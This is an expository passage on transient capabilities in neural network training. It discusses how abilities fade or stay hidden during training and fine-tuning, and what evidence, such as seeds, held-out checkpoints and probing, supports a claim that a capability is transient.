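The objection is correct, but it only requires a more careful claim. Reports of a fade should include the length of the run, and a run without a fade shows only that the ability lasted that long. In this network, the ability always ends at a rescaled time of 6.67, regardless of α. Ordinary transformers have no established time unit of this kind.

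A solution can also be permanent from one starting point and temporary from another, as *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* showed with identical attention heads.

### Distance from a simpler predictor

In the same attention task, the network's distance from each simpler predictor rises late in training. This shows only that the network now computes a different function, which may be better on every test of interest. Showing that the network has lost an ability requires testing it on data where the simpler predictor gives the right answer.

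Belrose and colleagues did this with their synthetic images, on which the classifiers' accuracy often fell below the chance level of 10 percent. Accuracy fell very little on handwritten digits, probably because the synthetic digits still look like real ones. How much accuracy fades therefore depends on how far the test data differ from the data the network goes on learning.

### Hidden or erased

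A network can stop showing an ability while its weights still contain much of what the ability requires. In the two-input diagonal network, the first input is off from time 6.67 to 23.3, while its accumulated gradient s₁ falls from 1 to −1. Suppose that during this period new data make s₁ rise at rate 0.2, as it did at the start of training. An untrained network would need 5 time units to switch the input on. For the trained network, the wait depends on when the data change:

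| Time of the change | Coefficient | s₁ | Wait until the input is back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 6.67 | 0 | 1 | Almost none |
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.6 | 8 |

In the limit of small α, the first input has no effect on the output at any of these times, so a behavioral test gives the same result each time. Brief retraining does distinguish them, because the network relearns faster than an untrained one at time 10 and more slowly at time 20.

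The most direct evidence of hidden knowledge comes from fine-tuning, where the training data change. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learned facts about two groups of fictional people and was then trained only on facts about new people. The new answers overlapped with those of only one group. Recall of the other group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered although the network never saw those facts again, and finally declined slowly.

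In their minimal model, recall collapses because fine-tuning raises the scores of answers that are common among the new facts, and all the facts share this shift. Suppose the correct old answer has a score of 5, the next best answer in its half of the vocabulary has 2, and the best answer in the other half has 1. If fine-tuning adds 6 to every score in the other half, the best answer there rises to 7 and the network answers wrongly, but the correct answer still leads its own half by 3. Undoing the shift in the model restored recall almost completely. Slower changes that differ from fact to fact cause the lasting loss.

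Other researchers look for forgotten information inside the network. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the information from the network's activations. It describes forgetting as a fast suppression of behavior combined with a slow drift in the representations. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) studies networks that learn one task after another. Linearly realigning their representations restored most of the lost performance, but with nearly all training methods some of the loss remained.

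There is less evidence from within a single training run. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the second layer could still help a network relearn in-context learning quickly after the ability had faded. They also took a network that had only ever learned the hybrid strategy and continued training it on the ordinary data. In-context learning did not appear when they started from late checkpoints, but this did not test recovery because the network had never had the ability. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, as the ability to reason by analogy faded, the embeddings lost the geometric alignment that supports it, which suggests that some of the underlying structure disappeared.

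Under the working definition, a capability is transient if its score falls, even if the network retains the underlying knowledge. Showing that the network has erased the knowledge requires further tests, such as probing or brief retraining. These tests also require a comparison with a network that never had the ability, because a probe or a few training steps might teach the task from scratch.

### When the fading score measures an error

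The linear network that briefly predicts that salmon can fly follows the same equations as a network that briefly gives a correct answer. Saxe and colleagues write that training minimizes "global rather than local prediction error". Nothing in the dynamics distinguishes an ability from a false prediction, so whether a visited solution counts as an ability depends on which answers the test treats as correct.

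Belrose and colleagues edited pictures from one class so that their pixel statistics matched those of another, for example giving a photograph of a dog the colors of the goldfish class. Early in training, classifiers often chose the class that supplied the statistics. One family of models did so for more than 40 percent of edited images after about 1,000 steps, then did so less often. The classifiers lost an ability if we treat "goldfish" as the correct answer, but became harder to fool if we treat "dog" as correct.

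The same question applies to the dropped input in the diagonal network. Its temporary coefficient has the wrong sign, so a test that counts a positive coefficient as success would record a lost capability when the network is correcting an error. Researchers should therefore decide which answers are correct before they look at the curve, but the objection doesn't undermine the definition.

### Evidence for a claim

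A claim that a capability is transient should begin with a named test whose chance level is known. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether BERT-style language models could infer an unfamiliar token's part of speech from its sentence. The models acquired this ability, then fell to chance fairly early in training. The results are averages over three random seeds, with error bars.

The fall must also be larger than measurement noise. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 70 percent, and researchers measure it with 400 new questions at each of 100 checkpoints. The highest score will typically be about 76 percent, so a later score of 70 looks like a fall of six points. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the peak checkpoint with one set of questions and measuring the fall with another.

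Some reversals depend on the random start, so it is important to repeat the run with different seeds. In Yang and colleagues' network with two features, the off-diagonal entry is equally likely to start positive or negative, and only a positive one produces the false improvement. If half of all runs show a reversal, the chance that five runs all do is about 3 percent. Individual curves are useful alongside the average because averaging runs that drop sharply at different times can produce a slow decline.

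Belrose and colleagues tested ten training runs for each of three small Pythia models, and five for a larger one, on text generated from simple word statistics. The curves varied very little across seeds. But agreement across seeds doesn't show that a capability will fade in other settings. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found that in-context learning had not completely disappeared after millions of steps on a synthetic task, and concluded that it might not fade there at all. Its theory suggests that fading depends on how hard each strategy is to learn.

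The training data should stay the same throughout, so that the loss of a capability isn't just forgetting after a change of task. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), language models acquired and then lost certain linguistic rules within a single run, although the text still contained evidence for those rules. The outcome depended on how often that evidence appeared, and editing the training text could change the outcome.

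None of this identifies the mechanism. Attributing the ability to a saddle also requires signs of a saddle, such as a gradient close to zero at the peak and a longer stay when the starting weights are smaller. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) describes a different mechanism, in which a network's first layer aligns with the direction that determines the target, then gradually loses this alignment as the weights drift along a surface on which the fast-changing variables have already settled.
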